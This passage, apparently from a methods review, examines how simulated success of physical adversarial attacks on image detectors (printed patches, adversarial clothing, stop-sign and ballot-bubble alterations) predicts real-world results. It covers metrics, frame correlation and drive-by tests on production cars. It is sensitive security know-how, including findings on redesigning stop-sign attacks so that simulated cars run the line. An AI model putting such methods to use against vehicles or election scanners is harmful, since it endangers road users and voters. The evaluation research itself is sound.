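A tester can compute all of these measures from simulated images, which cost far less than prints and photographs. The tester might then use the simulated scores to predict how often the printed objects will fool the model, which of several attacks will work best, or which individual objects will work. A simulation can predict one of these well and another badly. For example, if printing halved the success of every attack, the simulated scores would be far too high but would still rank the attacks correctly.

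### Wrong weights and wrong columns

The **simulation gap** is the success rate on transformed digital images minus the success rate on photographs or film. It can arise because the simulation gives conditions the wrong weights, or because it gives the wrong success rate within a condition. Let $s_c$ be the simulated success rate in condition $c$ and $r_c$ the rate for the printed objects. Let $t_c$ and $p_c$ be the probabilities of that condition in the simulation and in the physical test. For average success, the gap is

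$$\sum_c t_c s_c - \sum_c p_c r_c \;=\; \sum_c (t_c - p_c)\,s_c \;+\; \sum_c p_c\,(s_c - r_c)$$

The first sum on the right is the effect of the weights, and the second is the error within conditions.

If the simulation is right in every condition, the second sum is zero. The size of the first then depends on the *total variation distance* between the two distributions,

$$D = \frac{1}{2}\sum_c |t_c - p_c|$$

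which is the share of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Changing the weights shifts the average by at most $D$ times the difference between the best and worst columns, and so never by more than $D$. In the invented table of four objects, going from equal weights to 60% head-on views gives $D = 0.4$. The best column is 75% and the worst 50%, so the average can shift by at most 10 points, and it rises by 7.5.

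Average success lies between the success rates in the worst and best conditions, so a tester who trusts the simulated rate for each condition can bound the physical average without knowing how often each condition occurs. Predicting all-condition or any-condition success requires a more accurate simulation, one that is right about each object in each condition, because a condition's success rate can be correct even if the simulation is wrong about which objects succeed. None of these limits apply to physical conditions that the simulation left out.

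If the simulation is wrong about what happens under a given viewing condition, no summary of its results reliably predicts how printed objects will perform. An attack that works on every object in every simulated condition scores 100% on all the measures, but it may still fail on every print if the printer can't reproduce its colours.

Small simulation errors affect some measures more than others, though. Suppose an object works in all of 20 simulated conditions, and its print has an independent 5% chance of failing in each. Its expected average success falls only from 100% to 95%, but its chance of working in all 20 is 36%. If an object never works in simulation but its print has an independent 5% chance of working in each condition, it has a 64% chance of working at least once. Average success is probably the easiest of these three measures to predict from a slightly wrong simulation. That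 advantage disappears when the same error affects every condition, such as when a whole print comes out too dark.

Schack, Petrovic and Saukh (2024), in *Breaking the Illusion*, compared simulation with reality one condition at a time. They placed a printed patch, designed to stop YOLOv3 from detecting nearby objects, in an indoor scene with a cup, a tennis racket and a few other objects. They varied the patch's angle and size and the room's lighting, then made the same changes digitally. For angle and size, the physical and digital results followed the same pattern, although the patch's effect was stronger in the digital version. The patch tolerated about 40 degrees of rotation around two axes and about 20 around the third.

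The digital patch worked at every brightness, but the printed one stopped working once the scene was bright enough to overexpose the image. The detector then did as well as it did with no patch. No reweighting of the simulated results could have predicted this failure, because the patch worked in all of them.

Coloured light caused a similar problem. The group trained a small network to find the digital colour changes that best imitated a photograph taken under a coloured lamp. The detector's mean average precision was 0.14 on the imitation and 0.40 on the photograph, so the patch was much less effective in reality. The group used only 28 images for the network, and a better model of coloured light might reduce this gap. The whole study used a single scene.

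### Predicting how often printed objects will work

Tests on road signs show how much a success rate can depend on the quality of the simulation. *REAP* (Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2023) presents a benchmark built from 14,651 signs in real street photographs. It includes estimates of each sign's viewing angle and lighting, so that software can draw a patch onto the sign with matching perspective, brightness and contrast. The paper compares REAP-S, a version of the benchmark that sorts signs into 11 classes by shape and size, with a cruder simulation common in earlier work. The cruder simulation pastes a standard drawing of each sign onto a street photograph at a random position, rotated by up to 15 degrees. Among the signs detected without the patch, the success rate is the share that the detector misses or mislabels when the patch is added.

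| Detector | Small patch, synthetic signs | Small patch, REAP-S | Large patches, synthetic signs | Large patches, REAP-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 73.1% | 39.2% | 99.6% | 82.0% |
| YOLOF | 88.6% | 38.9% | 100.0% | 86.1% |
| DINO | 56.9% | 28.0% | 96.4% | 83.5% |
| Faster R-CNN, adversarially trained | 43.9% | 5.1% | 98.8% | 53.6% |
| YOLOF, adversarially trained | 73.4% | 12.7% | 98.9% | 64.3% |
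| DINO, adversarially trained | 22.6% | 0.1% | 52.7% | 4.3% |

The small patch is ten inches square, and the large attack uses two patches of ten by twenty inches. The synthetic score is too high in every row, but the gap varies too much for a standard correction. Small patches scored about 73% on synthetic signs against both the ordinary Faster R-CNN and the adversarially trained YOLOF, but on REAP-S they scored 39.2% against Faster R-CNN and 12.7% against YOLOF. Synthetic scores near 100% are even less informative. Large patches scored between 96% and 100% against five detectors on synthetic signs, but between 54% and 86% against the same detectors on REAP-S.

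Hingun and colleagues made separate patches for each test, so the two columns compare different patches as well as different simulations. For the adversarially trained Faster R-CNN, they also tested patches made on synthetic signs against REAP-S. Those patches scored 2.7%, lower than the 5.1% for patches made on the realistic signs, so the difference in patches can't explain the fall from 43.9%, at least for that detector.

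Lighting mattered more than geometry here too. Leaving out the lighting step raised the attack's success rate by 23 points against YOLOF and 14 points against Faster R-CNN, while simplifying the perspective had a much smaller effect.

However, REAP is itself a simulation. To check its realism, the group photographed 11 signs in each of four scenes, with and without a real patch, which gave 44 pairs. They drew the patch digitally onto the photograph without one and measured how far its corners and colours were from those of the real patch. They did not report whether the detector produced the same output for both. The 39.2% is a more believable simulated score than the 73.1%, but the study doesn't show how far it is from the physical success rate.

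Printing alone can remove most of an attack's effect. Biton, Shams and colleagues (2025), in *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, made patches for five objects, including a car, a stop sign and a cup, and tested them against two detectors. The detectors' average confidence was 0.97 with no patch, 0.66 with a patch added digitally, and 0.90 with the same patch printed as a sticker. The printed patches lowered confidence by less than a quarter as much as the digital ones, even though the group used a professional printer costing about $35,000 and a camera half a metre from the object. If boxes with a confidence below 0.5 had been discarded, the digital patches would have succeeded in two of the ten tests and the stickers in none.

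The group blames inaccurate colours and camera noise, and gets around both by optimising patches with a projector and a camera instead of a simulation. As evidence, it compares digital patches with their printed stickers. The largest change in any pixel averaged 221 on a scale from 0 to 255, compared with 75 between photographs of an unchanged scene taken 30 seconds apart. The share of pixels that differed is much weaker evidence, because it was 99% for a sticker and 78% even for the repeated photographs.

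A printed attack can also do about as well as its simulation. Woo and Lee measured *objectness*, a detector's confidence that a box contains any object. In simulation, a patch on a car's roof lowered objectness by 73%, and strips around the car lowered it by 86%. When they filmed printed versions on two parked cars in sunlight, the roof patch lowered average objectness by 71 to 75%, but the strips lowered it by only 25 to 57%. The digital and physical figures average slightly different things, so they are only roughly comparable, but the roof patch kept nearly all of its simulated effect, while the strips lost between a third and 70% of theirs. Woo and Lee suggest that the strips depend on their exact position relative to the car, which is perfect in simulation but not on a road, whereas the roof patch moves with the car.

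The filmed tests did not include a random patch for comparison. In simulation, a random roof patch lowered objectness by 29%, so some of the printed patch's effect probably comes from covering the roof. In one car-park test, the optimised patch lowered objectness by only 25%, and a random patch might have done as well.

*Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* has the closest match between simulated and physical results. The physical results come from 6,000 video frames of volunteers turning on the spot in clothing with heat-blocking squares sewn inside.

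| Clothing | Simulation | Indoors | Outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised pattern | 86.4% | 80.1% | 76.9% |
| Random pattern | 38.2% | 26.5% | 23.0% |
| Ordinary | 4.7% | 7.1% | 8.4% |
| Optimised minus random | 48.2 points | 53.6 points | 53.8 points |

The simulated success rate of the optimised clothing was 6 to 10 points too high. But the random pattern lost even more of its effect in reality, so the simulation underestimated the optimised pattern's advantage over the random one by more than 5 points. Whether a simulation overestimates or underestimates success can therefore depend on the control that a tester subtracts.

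Prediction was probably easier in this study because the researchers built their simulated people and clothes from real infrared photographs, and because the pattern consists of dark squares six centimetres wide, with no printed colours or fine detail to lose. Some of the remaining gap may be because the simulation and the physical test weighted conditions differently. The simulation used distances from 2.5 to 5 metres, while the volunteers stood at 3, 5 or 7. Distance can't have mattered much, though, since success stayed above 78% from 3 to 8 metres when the wearer faced the camera.

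The volunteers' poses had a larger effect. The simulated person stood with arms hanging down, and the clothing hid volunteers in that pose 81% of the time. The rate fell to 61% when they crossed their arms, which covered part of the pattern. The simulation did not include crossed arms, so its scores set no limit on the success rate in that pose.

### Predicting which attack will be strongest

A tester who only wants to compare attacks can use scores that are too high, as long as they are all too high by similar amounts. In the print test by Kurakin and colleagues, they were not, and the ranking of the three attacks reversed at the largest alterations. The least-likely-label method was the strongest on digital files and the weakest in photographs, while the single-step method went from weakest to strongest. The other many-step method stayed in between, succeeding on 72% of files and 51% of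 photographs.

A slightly better simulation would have ranked the attacks correctly. In Kurakin and colleagues' tests with artificial changes such as blur, the single-step attacks survived best and the least-likely-label attacks worst, as they did in the photographs. The misleading ranking came from testing unmodified files, which measured success under only one, unusually favourable condition.

The same caution applies to the largest print test discussed here. *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (Kamal, Eada and colleagues, 2026) studied models that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a paper ballot. The team printed and scanned 144,000 altered bubbles, covering four models, six kinds of attack and six sizes of alteration. Of the six attacks, the $\ell_\infty$ attack limits the largest change to any pixel, the $\ell_1$ attack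 limits the sum of all the changes, the $\ell_2$ attack limits the square root of the sum of their squares, and the other three limit the number of pixels changed.

The table shows the share of bubbles that each model still read correctly after alterations that a panel of election-security experts had judged too faint to notice. Lower figures mean a stronger attack.

| Model | $\ell_\infty$: digital → printed | $\ell_1$: digital → printed | $\ell_2$: digital → printed | Unaltered, printed |
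|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 50.0% → 58.3% | 50.0% → 60.3% | 50.0% → 55.2% | 97.7% |
| VGG-16 | 0.0% → 100.0% | 50.0% → 70.8% | 0.0% → 94.6% | 97.2% |
| ResNet-20 | 0.0% → 100.0% | 0.0% → 97.1% | 0.0% → 98.9% | 97.6% |
| CaiT | 50.0% → 54.0% | 49.9% → 50.1% | 49.8% → 50.3% | 99.4% |

Kamal and colleagues conclude that $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ attacks are strongest digitally, while $\ell_1$ is strongest in print for three of the four models. The evidence for this reversal is strong for VGG-16, which the $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ attacks fooled on every digital bubble but almost no printed ones, while the $\ell_1$ attack still worked on 29% of prints. The evidence is weak for the other two models. For CaiT, the printed $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ attacks differ by two bubbles in a thousand. ResNet-20 read printed bubbles with the $\ell_1$ alteration almost as well as unaltered ones, so the attacks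 had too little effect to rank meaningfully.

Every bubble went through the same printer and lay flat in the same scanner, so there was practically only one viewing condition. Reweighting therefore can't explain the reversal for VGG-16, which must come from errors within that condition. However, the digital test didn't simulate printing or scanning. It shows that raw digital scores predict printed results poorly, but leaves open whether a simulation with blur and noise would have ranked the attacks correctly.

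Someone choosing a model by the digital test would have rejected the two that were most robust in print. Against the strongest attack in digital form, VGG-16 and ResNet-20 read no bubbles correctly, and the other two models read about half. In print, ResNet-20 was the most robust of the four by a wide margin, and VGG-16 came second.

Before classification, each scan passed through a network trained to remove printing noise, which may also have removed some attacks. The results therefore describe printing, scanning and cleaning together, and the attacks could rank differently in a system without the cleaning step. VGG-16 classified printed bubbles with the $\ell_\infty$ alteration more accurately than unaltered ones (100% against 97.2%), so something other than the attack affects these figures by a few points.

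Printing sometimes made an attack stronger. One attack that changes few pixels fooled CaiT on 0.3% of digital bubbles and 8.1% of printed ones, although the model misclassified only 0.6% of unaltered prints. A low digital success rate therefore doesn't guarantee that the printed object is harmless.

Kamal and colleagues also found that the attacks that print most faithfully are not the ones that work best in print. By two of their three measures, the most faithful attack was one that changes a single pixel, and it had almost no effect in print. That attack was nearly useless in digital form too, so the three attacks in the table make a fairer comparison. Of these, $\ell_1$ was the least faithfully printed by all three measures, yet it was the strongest in print against VGG-16.

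*Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* provides evidence that simulated success does predict physical success. The researchers attached a screen to life-size cardboard cut-outs of celebrities and displayed each patch in turn, which kept position, pose and lighting identical. They compared an established patch with two new ones built from coarser blocks of colour. In digital tests, the new patches reduced the detector's average precision to 22.2% and 16.3%, compared with 25.0% for the old one. On the cut-outs, the new patches also lowered the detector's confidence more than the old one did at most distances and angles, though all the results were erratic, with large spikes at some distances.

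The experiment is a good way to compare patches because it holds the conditions fixed while the patch changes. It is a less demanding test of prediction than the ballot study, because a screen avoids printing errors and all three patches came from similar methods. The researchers also tried the patches on detectors they hadn't used to make them, but left out the physical results because they "were not good enough to be reported". If other groups do the same, published work will make digital scores look like better predictors than they are.

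Simulation predicts rankings best when the differences are large. Across the 18 combinations of six detectors and three patch sizes in REAP-S, the rank correlation between the synthetic and the realistic scores is about 0.91, where 1 would mean the same order in both. Most of this agreement probably comes from two strong effects, since larger patches and detectors without adversarial training favour the attacker in any test. The thermal clothing shows similar agreement in a physical test. Its success rates against six detectors not used in its design ranged from 26% to 58% in simulation and from 19% to 50% on volunteers, with the detectors in the same order in both. A second design, optimised jointly against three detectors, had a higher success rate than the first against all six, both in simulation and in reality.

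Whether a ranking in simulation holds in print can also depend on the metric. Woo and Lee's primary metric was reduction in objectness, and by that metric their strips beat the roof patch in simulation, but the roof patch did better in print. Simulated mean average precision, where a lower value means a more successful attack, did predict the printed order, at 5.98% with the roof patch and 7.46% with the strips. This is no reason to prefer mean average precision in general, because a coin toss would have had an even chance of getting this one comparison right.

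### Predicting which objects will work

An attacker with many candidate patterns might print only those with the best simulated scores. Whether this helps depends on how the score and the pattern's durability are related. Kurakin and colleagues' comparison of random images with preselected, high-confidence attacks gave these results for the largest alterations:

| Method | Fooled the classifier in photographs: random | Fooled it: preselected | Destroyed by photographing: random | Destroyed: preselected |
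|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-step | 63.6% | 94.9% | 12.5% | 5.1% |
| Many-step | 51.0% | 40.0% | 40.4% | 60.0% |
| Least-likely-label | 40.0% | 12.5% | 72.2% | 87.5% |

The first two columns exaggerate the harm that preselection did to the many-step methods, because the preselected set excludes images that the classifier gets wrong even when clean. The destruction rates exclude such images from both sets, so they are the fairer comparison. Each rate is based on about 100 images or fewer, but at all four sizes of alteration, preselected attacks were destroyed more often for both many-step methods and less often for the single-step one.

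Kurakin and colleagues think that many-step methods reach very high confidence through especially delicate patterns. If so, high confidence on a digital file is partly a sign of fragility. Success over many simulated conditions should better predict success in print, because an attack that depends on exact pixel values would fail under simulated blur or noise. Kurakin and colleagues found support for this when they tested whole methods with artificial changes, but they did not check whether the individual images that survived those changes also survived printing.

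The few results on individual objects are discouraging. Biton and colleagues' digital patches lowered YOLOv3's confidence to 0.24 for a cup and 0.25 for a potted plant. With the printed patches, confidence was 0.58 for the cup and 0.87 for the plant, compared with 0.81 for the plant with no patch. The printed patch had a clear effect on the cup and none on the plant, even though the simulated scores were almost identical. In REAP-S, each class of sign has its own patch, and Hingun and colleagues found no clear relationship across classes between success on synthetic signs and success on realistic ones.

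Objects chosen for their high simulated scores will on average score lower when printed, even if the simulation is unbiased over all objects. A simulated score reflects both the object's real strength and the simulation's errors, and the highest-scoring objects are likely to be those whose scores the errors raised. The effect grows with the number of candidates, and it should be particularly strong for patterns that an optimiser has adjusted to score well in the same simulation.

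### An experiment to compare the measures

None of the studies discussed here compares average, all-condition and quantile scores as predictors for the same printed objects. Most report a single average, and several obtained it from digital images with no simulated conditions. Which measure predicts best is therefore an open question. One argument for average success is that it magnifies small errors the least. But a stricter measure might still separate attacks that all average close to 100%, as with the large patches on synthetic signs. An object that works even in the hardest simulated conditions may also be more likely to work when the printer gets its colours wrong.

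To settle the question, a tester would need objects on which the measures disagree. A hundred might be enough, with twenty from each of five attack methods. Within each method, the tester should choose some objects with similar averages but different all-condition results. The twenty from each method should include objects with low scores, because printing only the best would hide most of the relationship between simulated and physical success. The set should also include unaltered objects and objects with random patterns.

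The tester would simulate each object in perhaps 20 combinations of distance, angle and light, and record whether it succeeds in each. From these results the tester would calculate average success, all-condition success, any-condition success and several points on the coverage curve, and publish them before printing anything. All-condition success is only a yes or no for a single object, so it would help to record the margin between the wrong and right labels too, as in multi-level splitting. The lowest margin across all conditions, or the margin an object exceeds in 90% of them, would give a graded version of the strict measures.

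Three photographs of each object in each condition would give 6,000 photographs, the same as the number of frames in the main test of the thermal clothing. Testing a few conditions that the simulation left out, such as overexposure and coloured light, would show how well the predictions hold outside the simulated conditions. The tester should also print some objects twice. If two prints of the same file give very different results, no simulated score can predict either of them well.

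The analysis would treat the three kinds of prediction separately. For the level of success, the tester would reweight the simulated columns to match the physical conditions and measure the remaining gap, which is the error within conditions. For the ranking of attacks, the tester would compare the order of the five methods under each measure with their order in print. Five methods give only ten pairs, so this comparison would need repeating with other methods before anyone relied on it. For individual objects, the tester would correlate each simulated measure with physical success within each method, because a correlation across all 100 objects could reflect differences between methods.

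The best predictor may well depend on which physical result is being predicted. Simulated success across all conditions might be the best predictor of which prints work in every condition but a poor predictor of how often they work on average, so each measure needs to be tested against each outcome.

A much smaller experiment would estimate the correlation too imprecisely to be very useful. With 100 objects, an observed correlation of 0.5 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.34 to 0.63, which is too wide to separate two measures of similar quality unless the tester compares them on the same objects. With ten objects, the interval is about −0.19 to 0.86. Most studies that print their objects have fewer than ten, and even objects made with the same method can differ widely. The success rates of Athalye and colleagues' turtle and baseball differed by 23 percentage points.

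## Filmed objects: from the share of frames to the event that matters

In many physical tests, the tester films an adversarial object instead of photographing it, moving the camera past the object or the object past the camera. The tester then runs the model on each frame and reports the *frame share*, the percentage of frames in which the attack works. Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero (2020), in *Robust Assessment of Real-World Adversarial Examples*, described the frame share as the usual measure for physical attacks, and researchers still use it in 2026.

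### An average over the camera's path

The share of frames in which an attack succeeds is an average over viewing conditions, with each condition weighted by the time the camera spends in it. A car moving at constant speed $v$ with a camera that records $\eta$ frames per second captures $\eta(D_1 - D_2)/v$ frames between distances $D_1$ and $D_2$ from a sign, so every metre of road gets the same weight. If the car slows down as it approaches, the last few metres get more weight.

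In *AdROD*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) drove towards a stop sign with a printed patch meant to hide it from a YOLO detector. The patch had no effect from 20 to 12 metres, then worked in 78% of frames from 12 to 8 metres, all frames from 8 to 4 metres, and 46% from 4 metres to 1. At constant speed, it would work in about 45% of all frames if filming started at 20 metres and 77% if it started at 12.

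Weighting each metre of a drive equally gives more weight to small apparent sizes, because a sign's width in pixels is inversely proportional to its distance. In a drive from 40 metres to 4, the sign becomes ten times as wide, but half the frames come from beyond 22 metres, where it is less than twice its starting width. A simulation that draws the width uniformly gives those small sizes only 9% of the weight. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, found that earlier attacks on stop signs had sampled sizes uniformly, so their transformation distributions didn't match a real drive.

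In *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) printed patterns on shirts and trousers to hide the wearer from Faster R-CNN. They optimised one set of clothes against the undefended detector and another jointly against that detector and two defended versions. Two people turned in circles in front of a fixed camera, and the researchers took evenly spaced frames from the video. The attack counted as successful in a frame if no "person" box with a confidence above 0.5 overlapped the true box by more than 0.5.

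| Detector | Clothes made for the undefended detector | Clothes made for three versions |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 96.1% | 96.1% |
| Adversarially trained | 5.5% | 64.8% |
| Smoothing of sharp colour changes (LGS) | 28.1% | 82.8% |
| Clipping of strong internal signals (FNC) | 95.3% | 98.4% |

Across all nine defences tested, the jointly optimised clothes had a frame share of 64.8% to 98.4%, averaged over a full circle of viewing angles. At 4 metres, most defences did best when the wearer stood side-on, but from the front the clothes worked more than 80% of the time against every defence. A camera facing people as they walk down a corridor would therefore probably record a frame share above 64.8% for the adversarially trained detector. The filmed results include no ordinary clothes for comparison, although in simulation a random pattern had little effect on the undefended detector.

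### Correlated frames

Every rate in the clothing results is a whole number of 128ths, which suggests a test set of 128 frames, or 64 per person. If these were independent, the 95% Wilson interval for 64.8% would run from 56% to 73%. But frames of the same person share a body shape, a fit of the clothes and the light of that day. The usual correction for clustered data gives an *effective sample size* of

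$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

where $N$ is the total number of frames, $m$ the number in each run and $\rho$ the correlation between two frames from the same run. Even with a correlation of just 0.1, the 128 frames would carry as much information as 17.5 independent ones, and the interval would widen to between 42% and 83%.

The correlation can be far higher than 0.1. Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero fixed a camera in front of a green vase and filmed 500 frames in each of 20 scenes, which differed in distance, lighting and the position of a patch meant to hide the vase. In most scenes the result was nearly all or nothing. With their best patch, the detector missed the vase in all 500 frames of ten scenes and found it in all 500 frames of two others. Overall, it missed the vase in 75.9% of the 10,000 frames.

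The published counts give a correlation of about 0.80 between frames of the same scene, so the effective sample size is 10,000 / (1 + 499 × 0.80), or about 25. This raises the standard error from 0.4 to 8.5 percentage points. The correction assumes that the scenes were a random sample of possible scenes, which they weren't, but it is still closer to the truth than treating all 10,000 frames as independent.

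Filming for longer would hardly help, because as $m$ grows, the effective sample size approaches the number of runs divided by $\rho$, which is still about 25 here. Only new scenes add much information, so the unit to count for a filmed object is the run, such as one drive past a sign or one person's walk towards the camera.

Reporting the share of frames can make very few runs look like a large sample. In a vehicle security challenge, a camera filmed Wu and colleagues' patches at ten frames per second from a car moving at 20 km/h. One patch hid the sign from the undefended detector in 75.9% of frames, and two versions of their defence reduced this to 31.0% and 34.5%. All three rates are consistent with 29 frames, or about three seconds of film. That is probably a single pass, which is weak evidence of how often the patch would work on other passes.

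### Two clips with the same frame share

Suppose a pattern meant to hide a stop sign works in 60 of the 100 frames in each of two clips. In clip A, it hides the sign for the first 60 frames and fails for the last 40. In clip B, it repeatedly hides the sign for three frames and then fails for two.

Many driving systems wait for several detections before they act, so that one false alarm doesn't trigger the brakes. Their rules for confirming a sign can give very different results on the two clips:

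| Sign confirmed after | Clip A | Clip B |
|---|---|---|
| One detection | frame 61 | frame 4 |
| Three detections within ten frames, two of them consecutive | frame 63 | frame 9 |
| Three consecutive detections | frame 63 | never |

In their driving simulations, Wu and colleagues use a rule much like the second. Under either of the first two rules, clip A is much better for the attacker because it delays the reaction by more than 50 frames. Under the third, clip B is better because the system never confirms the sign.

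Frame order also matters after confirmation. If clip A ran backwards, all three systems would confirm the sign within three frames. The effect of the next 60 frames of failed detection would then depend on how long each system kept the sign in memory.

An *event-level measure* takes this order into account. One is the **longest run of successes**, which is 60 frames in clip A and three in clip B. Another is **success within a critical window**, which counts only the part of the approach where a detection could change the outcome. A car at speed $v$ that brakes at a constant rate $a$ needs a distance of $v^2/2a$ to stop. At 30 mph and 6 m/s², that is 15 metres, so a car that confirms the sign any closer than that can't stop before the line. The far end of the window is the distance at which the detector starts to find an unaltered sign, because beyond it the detector would miss the sign even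 without the attack.

The most direct measure is **system failure**, meaning that the car fails to stop or stops for a sign that isn't there. Testers still have to decide what counts as a failure. Wu and colleagues distinguish safe stops, marginal stops on or slightly past the line, and missed stops. *RACF* (2026) counts late braking as a failure even if the car eventually stops.

### From missed frames to missed stops

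Wang and colleagues tested how often published stop-sign attacks would make a car run the sign. They chose the strongest attack they could find for each of four detectors, printed the signs at full size and filmed them at a roadside angle from 45 to 4 metres away. They divided this range into nine segments, measured the detection rate in each and fed those rates into a driving simulator with a tracker, a route planner and brakes. They ran the simulation ten times at each of 25, 30 and 35 mph.

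The attacks succeeded in up to 71.2% of frames, but none made the car cross the stop line in any run. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the attacks failing at the distances that matter for braking. Under one attack, the detector still found the sign in 90.4% of frames at 15 to 20 metres, just before a car at 30 mph would have to brake, so the tracker never lost the sign.

The contrast between 71.2% and zero is less surprising given how often the detector missed the unaltered sign. YOLOv2, the detector behind the 71.2% figure, missed that sign 66.4% of the time, averaged over the same nine segments, and never detected it from beyond 20 metres. The attack added less than five points, so even without a tracker there was little reason to expect the attack to cause many accidents.

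The simulation may also have underestimated the weaker attacks. It dropped detections at random, at the rate measured for each distance. If it drew each frame independently, a 60% miss rate would give only a 4.7% chance of six misses in a row starting from any given frame. Six misses in a row are enough for some trackers to drop a sign. On film, the same miss rate could come from one long run of misses, as in clip A. A simulator that replayed the recorded sequences would avoid this problem.

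Wang and colleagues then redesigned three of the attacks for the distances that matter to a braking car:

| Detector | Frame share | Success in the critical window | Runs past the stop line |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 71.2% → 87.8% | 33.1% → 84.6% | 0% → 100% (25 mph) |
| YOLOv3 | 53.3% → 70.4% | 33.8% → 65.6% | 0% → 100% (30 mph) |
| YOLOv5 | 41.0% → 62.3% | 26.6% → 57.4% | 0% → 80% (30 mph) |

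Frame share rose by 17 to 21 points, while the failure rate rose by 80 to 100. By frame share, the original YOLOv2 attack looks stronger than the redesigned YOLOv5 attack, even though it never caused a violation and the YOLOv5 attack usually did. The detectors and speeds differ, so this isn't a controlled comparison of the two attacks, but it shows how poorly frame share can predict violations. Success within the critical window ranks the two attacks correctly.

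The car's speed alone can change the outcome for the same film. Wang and colleagues also tested an earlier group's adversarial T-shirt, which is meant to hide a pedestrian. With YOLOv5, the detection rate at each distance was the same for every speed, but the simulated car hit the pedestrian in 0% of runs at 25 mph, 10% at 30 mph and 60% at 35 mph.

Wu and colleagues, who used a patch from the redesigned attack, also found that it made their simulated car's stops rapidly worse as speed increased. Without a patch, the car stopped safely at every speed from 20 to 40 km/h. At 40 km/h, the undefended car missed more than half of its stops even after the researchers weakened the patch by moving its brightness 60% of the way towards that of its surroundings.

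An attack that creates a false sign needs persistence for a different reason. In *Dynamic Deception*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) dressed simulated pedestrians in T-shirts with a flower pattern altered so that a driving model would mistake it for a stop sign. When two pedestrians stood still, the model detected a stop sign an average of 25.8 times per run, but the car did not stop for one in any of the ten runs. When they walked alongside the car, the average fell to 22.3 detections per run, but the car stopped in five of the ten runs. The researchers think the moving pattern stayed in view long enough to slow the car before the junction.

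The evidence that movement matters is reasonably good, since five stops against none would be unlikely by chance. There is only weak evidence that the adversarial alteration matters, because the same flower without it stopped the car in three runs out of ten, and ordinary shirts did so in one. Ten runs are too few to distinguish these rates, however many frames each run contains.

### Tests on commercial cars

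*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues, 2019) reported an early drive-by test in which altered signs fooled the sign recognition of a production car. Most of the group behind the 2023 simulations later ran a larger test, described in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. They used four recent car models from leading brands, of which two recognise stop signs and three recognise speed limits. They made hiding patterns with three published methods, using two publicly available detectors as stand-ins for the cars' own software. This gave 30 combinations of pattern, sign and car. They drove past each sign three times and counted the attack as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

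Two combinations succeeded in all three passes and the other 28 failed in all three, so the overall success rate was 6.67%. The papers that introduced the methods had reported an average of 51.6% on unfamiliar detectors. With only three passes per combination, the individual rates are much less certain than the overall rate, which pools all 90 passes. At 95% confidence, a combination that failed every time could have a true success rate as high as 63%, and one that succeeded every time could have a rate as low as 37%.

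To test whether the cars stored the signs they detected, the researchers showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, then drove past the spot. Three of the four car models kept the sign in memory until they had passed it. In these models, a pattern meant to hide a real sign must therefore work for the whole approach, and a false sign has to be detected only once.

Memory doesn't explain the pattern of results very well, though. All six patterns failed against the one car without this memory, and both successes were against a car that had it. Poor transfer from the stand-in detectors probably explains much of the pattern. The cars also drove at only 5 mph. At that speed the last 50 metres take more than 22 seconds, compared with under four at 30 mph, so the cars had many more chances to detect each sign than they would have on a road.

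To estimate the effect of memory without a car, the study combines frame shares from different distances. Divide the approach, of length $d$, into $n$ equal segments, and let $f_i$ be the frame share in segment $i$. If a car at speed $v$ needs time $t$ to memorise a sign, it has $d/vt$ chances to do so, spread evenly over the segments. The estimated success of a hiding attack is

$$\text{SysHA} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} f_i^{\,d/(nvt)}$$

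and that of an attack that makes a false sign appear is

$$\text{SysAA} = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1 - f_i)^{\,d/(nvt)}$$

The YOLOv2 attack succeeded in 41.8%, 10.0%, 23.8%, 65.4%, 99.9% and 100% of frames in six five-metre segments, ordered from nearest to farthest. The average of these shares is 56.8%, but SysHA is 6.6%. For two other hiding attacks, the average was 87.1% and SysHA 45.1% for one, and 47.5% and 5.2% for the other.

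The product is also less affected than the average by segments where the detector fails without any attack. In the 2023 tests, which gave the same rates for this attack, YOLOv2 couldn't detect even a clean sign in the two farthest segments. Including them raises the average from 35% to 57% but barely changes the product, because the rates there are so close to 1.

SysHA is still a rough estimate. The 6.6% is an average over three speeds and twenty values of $t$, from 0.05 seconds to one second. At 30 mph, the formula gives 15% if the car needs one second to memorise a sign and 2% if it needs half a second. The formula also treats the segments as independent, so the true rate could be higher if failures cluster in the same runs, as correlated frames suggest.

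The two formulas can rank the same attacks in opposite orders. One earlier paper proposed a hiding attack and an appearing attack, and the hiding attack succeeded in about three times the share of frames. When memory was taken into account, the appearing attack scored 87.6% and the hiding attack 45.1%. Later results on real cars fit this. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that false signs fooled two commercial systems in 97% of drive-bys, with ten passes per scenario. The researchers moved the car away after each pass to clear its memory, because a success could otherwise have carried over into the next pass.

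### Averages, minimums and quantiles over time

If each frame of a run is treated as a condition, event-level measures turn out to be the measures from earlier sections, applied over time:

| Event | What the attack must do | Measure over time |
|---|---|---|
| A car with memory never registers a real sign | Work at every moment when the car could memorise the sign | All-condition |
| A car with memory registers a false sign | Work at one such moment | Any-condition |
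| A system that needs three detections in ten frames never confirms a real sign | Work in at least eight frames of every ten-frame window | Quantile, at 80% |
| A tracker drops a real sign after $R$ missed frames | Work in $R$ consecutive frames at least once | All-condition within a window, any-condition across windows |

The last row is equivalent to asking whether the longest run of successes is at least $R$. With $h_s = 1$ if the attack works in frame $s$ and 0 otherwise, it can be written as

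$$\max_{u}\;\min_{u \le s < u+R}\; h_s = 1$$

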